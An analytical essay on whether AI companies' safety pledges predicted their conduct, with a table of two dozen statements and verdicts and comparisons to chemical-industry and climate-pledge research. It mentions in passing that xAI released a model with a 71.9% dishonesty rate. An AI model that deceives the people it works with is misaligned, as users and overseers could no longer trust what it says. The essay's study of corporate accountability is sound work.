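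Meeting the same deadlines requires more change at some companies than at others. METR was already examining Anthropic's work when the accord was signed in September, and OpenAI had already promised to admit outside evaluators, so hiring an auditor may change little at either company. The Future of Life Institute had found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, and had urged Meta and Google DeepMind to arrange audits of their safety practices. A new safety team at SpaceX, or a properly independent auditor at Meta or Google, would therefore be better evidence that the accord had changed something.

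Missing a deadline should change an outsider's opinion of a company much more than meeting one. Suppose 95 of 100 careful companies would hire an auditor by 31 December, and 80 of 100 careless ones would do the same because they can choose a friendly firm and give it a narrow task. A company that meets the deadline then has a 54% chance of being careful, up from 50%, while one that misses it has a 20% chance. These figures are invented, but a careless company would find it much easier to hire an auditor than to give it real access.

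By 6 December none of the deadlines had passed. Stan points out that the companies have not agreed on a date by which the auditors must finish. So in February 2027, outsiders may know that all six companies have auditors but not what any of the auditors found.

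## Which kinds of statement predicted conduct

None of the deadlines in the White House accord has passed, but most of the earlier statements are old enough to judge. The table groups the main statements by kind. Several come from policies and pledges that companies published separately from any deal. The cost column lists what a company stood to lose by keeping its word.

| Date | Parties | Kind of claim | Cost to the speaker | Who could check it | What followed | Verdict |
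|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Microsoft, OpenAI | Values: safety "front and center" | None | Nobody | A reported test in India without the safety board's clearance | Untestable |
| January 2023 | OpenAI, Microsoft | Values: "prioritize safety" | None | Nobody | Shorter tests, closed safety teams | Untestable |
| November 2023 | Google Cloud, Anthropic | Values: "bold and responsible" | None | Nobody | Nothing that could contradict it | Untestable |
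| Late 2024 | Anthropic with Palantir, OpenAI with Anduril | Values: "responsible" military AI | None | Nobody | Wartime use of Claude | Untestable |
| January 2014 | Google, DeepMind | Procedure: an ethics board | Low unless DeepMind built AGI | Insiders | Members never named | Untestable |
| January 2023 | OpenAI, Microsoft | Procedure: joint reviews of lessons | Low | Insiders | Complaints from India overlooked | Untestable |
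| July 2023 | Google, White House | Procedure: publish safety reports | Low | Anyone | Gemini 2.5 Pro report three weeks late | Broken, then met |
| September 2023 | Anthropic, Amazon | Procedure: test models before release | Moderate | Readers of its reports, later METR | Tests took place, with four disclosed lapses | Kept |
| September 2023 | Anthropic, Amazon | Procedure: a safety policy that included a pause | High if rivals were close | Anyone | Pause dropped in February 2026 | Weakened |
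| December 2023 | OpenAI | Procedure: safeguards for dangerous models | High if rivals were close | Anyone, in part | Exception for rivals' releases added in 2025 | Weakened |
| May 2024 | 16 companies, two governments | Procedure: a safety framework by February 2025 | Low | Anyone | Ten companies fell short | Broken by ten |
| August 2025 | xAI | Procedure: a dishonesty rate below 50% | Moderate | Anyone, from xAI's figures | Model released at 71.9% | Broken |
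| 2025 | Google | Procedure: reassess a much-improved model | Moderate | Anyone, in part | Second condition added in April 2026 | Weakened |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | Procedure: "employee-like access" for evaluators | High | The evaluators | Much narrower access so far | Too early |
| September 2026 | Six companies, White House | Procedure: safety teams and auditors | Low to moderate | Anyone, in part | First deadlines on 31 December | Too early |
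| July 2023 | OpenAI | Resources: 20% of its computing power | High | Insiders | Safety team received far less | Broken |
| October 2023 | Frontier Model Forum | Resources: a fund of over $10 million | Very low | Anyone | Two rounds of grants | Kept |
| 2019 | Microsoft, OpenAI | Binding: AGI outside Microsoft's licence | High once AGI was near | The two companies | Rewritten, then dropped in 2026 | Weakened |
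| January 2023 | OpenAI | Binding: control by a non-profit | High for investors | The directors | Directors dismissed Altman, who returned | Kept, narrowly |
| October 2025 | OpenAI, two attorneys general | Binding: a committee that can halt releases | High | The attorneys general | Extra independent director appointed | Kept where visible |
| June 2018 | Google | Limit: no weapons | Low at first | Anyone | Removed in February 2025 | Weakened |
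| Before 2024 | OpenAI | Limit: no military use | Low at first | Anyone, in part | Narrowed in January 2024 | Weakened |
| February 2026 | Anthropic, Pentagon | Limit: no mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons | Its defence business | Anyone, as to the refusal | Refused to drop either limit | Kept |
| February 2026 | OpenAI, Pentagon | Limit: three red lines | Low, since it gained a customer | The two parties | Surveillance term tightened | Untestable so far |

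Seven of the 24 statements are untestable and two are too recent to judge. Companies kept five of the other 15, weakened six and broke four.

### Comparing the kinds

The record gives little sign that companies that make warm values statements about safety also tend to behave well. OpenAI spent more than six months making GPT-4 safer, mostly before it wrote about the need to "prioritize safety" in January 2023. In 2024, it spent only one week testing GPT-4o for catastrophic risks. Among companies that left such language out of their announcements in 2026, xAI was under investigation and Anthropic was holding back its strongest model. Nearly every large developer has made a values statement at some point, so there are very few without one to compare them with.

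Procedural promises have a mixed record. Anthropic kept its promise to test, and what it published about its tests grew from overviews in 2024 to risk reports that METR reviewed, though it had chosen this course before Amazon invested. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all weakened rules that might have delayed a release.

Companies also broke promises that would have been easy to keep. Publishing a document on time takes little effort, but a company also loses little by publishing late if nobody penalizes it. Wang and colleagues found something similar in the White House commitments. The 16 companies averaged 34% on the commitment to reward outsiders who report flaws, and eight scored zero. A reward scheme works only if outsiders know about it, so a company that ran one had no reason to hide it.

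The Seoul pledge allows a rough before-and-after comparison of the companies that signed it. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts 20 signatories, including later ones, and reports that eight had not published a framework. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs before the summit, so nine of the other 17 published one after signing, though legal deadlines may also have pushed some of them. Signatories also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards could not keep its risks below a threshold. This promise was easier to make than it sounds because each company sets its own threshold.

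The companies kept their cheaper pledge, which was to finance a fund, but OpenAI broke its more expensive pledge of a share of its computing power. Outsiders could check the first pledge because the fund names its grantees, but they couldn't check the second because OpenAI publishes no accounts of its computing power. Two cases can't show whether cost or secrecy mattered more. No rival published a comparable share of computing power, and OpenAI gave no figure for the period before its pledge.

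Binding terms lasted when the party able to enforce them gained nothing by giving them up. Microsoft and OpenAI both gained from dropping the AGI clause, but California and Delaware have no stake in OpenAI's sales.

OpenAI also seems to have changed its behaviour since it gave its safety committee formal powers. In 2022 Microsoft reportedly bypassed the safety board it shared with OpenAI, but the committee's chair testified that nobody resisted when the committee asked for delays. Some of those delays may have come before the states imposed their conditions. California now accuses OpenAI of withholding information.

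Limits on use lasted only where a company gave up business to keep them. Google and OpenAI each signed a military deal within a year of loosening their limits. Anthropic gave up its defence business to keep two of its limits, while OpenAI accepted weaker wording from the same customer in the same week. This is the clearest difference in conduct between companies in the record. But Anthropic's refusal to weaken those limits was a poor guide to whether it kept its other promises, such as its commitment to pause, which it had just dropped.

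### False promises and abandoned ones

A company may never intend to keep a promise, or it may intend to keep it and then give it up when rivals catch up. Its conduct in the first year or two helps distinguish these cases, since a sincere company starts committing resources to the promise before anyone forces it to.

Anthropic's commitment to pause looks sincere by this test, because a company that planned to ignore its policy would hardly have worked so hard to meet its requirements. Anthropic built the protections the policy required for models that might help make chemical or biological weapons, and put them in place in May 2025. Williams and Freund note that Holden Karnofsky, who led the policy's 2026 rewrite, has stressed how much effort this took.

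But Anthropic's commitment always had an exception. According to Williams and Freund, the 2023 version let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, let it do so if a rival was about to pass one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic had therefore allowed itself to respond to competition 16 months before it dropped the commitment. Karnofsky wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company could always revise the policy, but that it had been easy to get the impression of "binding ourselves to the mast".

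Reading the promise alone would have led someone to overestimate it, but the exceptions made what happened roughly predictable. How often a company rewrites its policy is also informative. Anthropic lists nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them dated between 24 February and 8 July 2026.

OpenAI's pledge of computing power comes closest to a promise that was false when made. One person familiar with the safety team said it had been short of computing power from the start, and Mira Murati reportedly said the commitment had never been realistic. But Jan Leike seems to have believed in the pledge when he helped launch the team. People in a company can have different intentions, and those who announce a pledge may not control the budget.

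False statements about the past are easier to identify than insincere promises, because nobody has to work out what the speaker intended. Microsoft's denial that it had tested GPT-4 in India was false, whether or not the spokesman knew it. The best evidence of intent behind a promise would be internal messages from the time, which usually become public only through a lawsuit such as Musk's. California's law on misleading safety statements raises the same difficulty, because it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

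A sincere promise still helps predict what a company will do, as long as the company can keep it without too much sacrifice. Anthropic's commitment to pause lasted 29 months, and Google's list of forbidden uses lasted almost seven years. Some of the promises now rated "kept" may just be newer. Anthropic's two military limits, for example, have been under serious pressure for less than a year.

### Rival explanations

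Perhaps cautious companies choose to make specific promises and would have behaved the same without them. The promises would still help an outsider predict conduct, because careless companies would be less likely to make them. But this possibility matters to a government deciding whether to collect more pledges, because a pledge that only identifies cautious companies doesn't change how careless ones behave. The AI cases aren't enough to settle this, since few include a good measure of conduct before the promise.

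Breaches of specific promises are also easier to detect. Suppose companies break half of their specific promises and half of their vague ones, and outsiders notice 90% of the specific breaches and none of the vague ones. The public record would then show companies breaking 45% of their specific promises and none of their vague ones, even though they broke both equally often. All four promises rated "broken" involved a number, a date or a document. The absence of any values statement rated "broken" is therefore not evidence that companies kept them.

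Even a specific promise needs someone to check whether it was kept. Lu (2025) examined 1,041 companies with targets for cutting carbon emissions by 2020. Eighty-eight companies missed their targets, and the targets of another 320 disappeared. The media covered only three of the 88 failures, and Lu found no significant market reaction to them. But when the companies first announced the targets, media sentiment and their environmental scores had improved significantly. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets* adds that journalists mostly relied on what the companies disclosed about the outcome. A company could therefore benefit from announcing a precise target and face almost no consequences for missing it.

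Famous companies get closer scrutiny, which distorts the AI record in a different way. Leaving aside the three group pledges, OpenAI is a party to 12 of the 21 statements in the table. Former employees, investigative reporters and a trial exposed much of what the public knows about its conduct. Nobody has looked as hard at Mistral or Samsung, so their shorter lists of known failures are weak evidence that they behaved better. A company can also hurt its record by being open, as Anthropic did when it let METR read its private risk report.

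### How little 15 verdicts can establish

If companies kept three of four promises of some kind, the estimated rate would be 75%, with a 95% confidence interval from 19.4% to 99.4%. At a true rate of 19.4%, companies would keep three or more of four promises about 2.5% of the time, and at 99.4% they would keep three or fewer about 2.5% of the time. With 30 of 40 promises kept, the interval would narrow to about 59% to 87%.

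The same method gives these intervals for the statements in the table that have a definite verdict:

| Kind of claim | Kept | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| Procedural promises | 1 of 7 | 0.4% to 58% |
| Resource pledges | 1 of 2 | 1% to 99% |
| Binding terms | 2 of 3 | 9% to 99% |
| Limits on use | 1 of 3 | 1% to 91% |

Companies seem to have kept binding terms much more often than procedural promises, but luck could easily explain the difference. They kept three of the ten commitments in total. If those three had been chosen at random, at least two would have been binding terms 18% of the time (22 of the 120 possible combinations).

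The uncertainty is larger than these intervals indicate. The method treats the promises as independent, but a handful of companies made nearly all of them, and one chief executive's attitude could affect the outcome of several. The verdicts are also debatable. Counting OpenAI's non-profit control as a failure, because the directors could not make Altman's dismissal last, would lower the score for binding terms to one of three. The table also over-represents statements that caused disputes, which probably makes companies look less reliable than they are.

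These numbers are too small to rank the kinds of statement by themselves. The case for preferring costly and enforceable claims rests more on companies' reasons for keeping or dropping each promise, and on research in industries with far more companies.

### Chemical plants and chief executives

The chemical industry's Responsible Care program is a close precedent for a joint safety pledge. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. Five years later the main American trade association created Responsible Care, a set of principles and more than 100 management practices that every member had to adopt. Members assessed their own progress each year, and the association had expelled none of them for falling short. One board member described the approach as gentle, with no force behind it.

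In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox tested the programme using official records of toxic releases from 1987 to 1996, covering 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each plant's releases with the amount expected for its size and line of business. Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members. So were large and well-known companies, which had more to lose from the industry's bad reputation.

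Members then improved more slowly than non-members, relative to others in their line of business. The gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, but that method can detect an effect only in companies that joined or left during the period. They therefore advise caution in concluding that membership made companies worse, but they found no sign that it made them better. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted releases by nearly half in those years, so without the comparison with non-members, the association could have credited its programme with that improvement.

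A broader statement of values was no better at predicting conduct. In August 2019, 181 chief executives in the Business Roundtable, a group of large American companies, said they were committed to workers, communities and the environment as well as shareholders. *Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?* (Raghunandan and Rajgopal, 2023) compared 141 of the signatory companies with 3,961 others, weighted to resemble them in size, profitability and other respects. The signatory companies were 21 percentage points more likely to have broken a federal law in 2018 or 2020. The gap was 14 points for labour violations and 11 for environmental ones, and it did not shrink after they signed.

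One year of later conduct is a short test, especially when the year is 2020, but the result held when Raghunandan and Rajgopal compared two years before and after the signing. Commercial ratings of social responsibility nevertheless ranked the signatories above their peers. Raghunandan and Rajgopal attribute this to the ratings rewarding companies for how much they disclose. Scorecards for AI companies also depend heavily on published documents, so they may have the same flaw.

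### Text analysis of climate disclosures

In *How cheap talk in climate disclosures relates to climate initiatives* (2024), Bingler, Kraus and colleagues measured vagueness directly. They trained a language model to find climate commitments in annual reports and judge whether each was specific. Their "cheap talk index" is the share of commitments that were vague. They applied it to 14,584 reports from large companies for 2010 to 2020.

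Bingler and colleagues found that companies investors had targeted through the Climate Action 100+ campaign scored 4 to 6 percentage points lower than others on the index of vague commitments, while companies that publicly supported a voluntary disclosure standard scored 3 to 8 points higher. Companies with vaguer commitments increased their total emissions more in 2017 to 2020, but the link was not significant over the full period. Companies with bad environmental news also tended to make vaguer commitments, so some may respond to criticism with promises that are hard to check.

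Anthropic's 2023 post about Amazon would score about 71% on a similar index, since five of its seven safety claims named no procedure. Its 2026 post about Amazon would have no score because it contains no safety claims. The index can't distinguish a company that has moved its promises to another document from one that has stopped making them.

Other studies found a closer match between what companies said and what they did. *Do firms walk the climate talk?* (Dzieliński, Eugster and colleagues, 2022) examined calls in which managers discussed results with investors, from 4,921 companies between 2002 and 2024. Companies whose managers talked about climate more than the company's circumstances would predict later cut emissions more. The link was strongest for unscripted answers to questions, which suggests that prepared announcements are a poor guide to a company's intentions. *Walking the Talk?*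 (2025) surveyed 644 bank chief executives and heads of credit in 33 low- and middle-income countries. Banks that had signed international climate initiatives had greener practices than those that had not, but this could be because greener banks chose to sign.

Talk may be informative in these cases because investors punish it. Dzieliński and colleagues found that share prices fell when managers talked about climate more than expected. *Demystifying Cheap Sustainability Talks* (2025) offers a theory of how this could work. If investors take a green claim as a sign of lower profits, the claim lowers the company's share price, even though it is free to make and nobody can verify it. By the same logic, a safety claim would be more believable if investors expected it to delay products. But "responsible AI" in a cloud company's press release is more likely to reassure customers than to alarm shareholders,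 so investors probably don't punish it.

### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

AI companies resemble the chemical producers. One company's accident can damage them all, as the Hugging Face attack threatened to do, so each benefits from a joint pledge even if it changes nothing itself. Their trade association belongs to its members. Most of the companies' pledges also specify activities, such as testing or writing a framework, but not how safe the result must be. The same was true of Responsible Care, whose members could comply while polluting as much as before.

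The biggest difference between the chemical industry and AI is in measurement. King and Lenox had ten years of official data on toxic releases, and they warn that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. AI has no equivalent of pounds of chlorine per plant. Companies design many of their own tests, and the worst outcomes may be so rare that a careless company has a clean record for years. About a dozen AI companies have published frameworks, compared with 1,500 companies in the chemical study, and they revise these frameworks faster than anyone could evaluate them.

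It is also unclear whether the worst AI companies are the most eager to sign pledges, as the worst polluters were. The highest-scoring developers signed the White House commitments first, which suggests the opposite, but those scores measure disclosure. AI companies also compete for a small number of researchers, some of whom care a lot about safety. An AI company that breaks a promise may therefore lose staff, a risk that chemical companies did not face, although OpenAI lost many of its safety researchers and continued to grow.

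Nuclear power may be a better guide to what would make joint pledges work. After comparing the two industries, King and Lenox suggest that self-regulation needs "informed outsiders" who can impose penalties. American nuclear operators also formed an association to police themselves, but theirs was backed by a government regulator that could shut a plant. The association twice passed its findings to the regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, a Tuck School of Business account of King's later work, similarly concludes that successful programmes often rely on third parties to check compliance and on some outside threat to discipline members.

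OpenAI's agreements with California and Delaware come closest to that arrangement, because each state can go to court and neither profits from the company's products. METR is an informed outsider at Anthropic, but it depends on Anthropic's permission and cannot punish the company. Voluntary promises would carry more weight if a regulator could stop an unsafe model, because a company that broke one would risk more than bad publicity.
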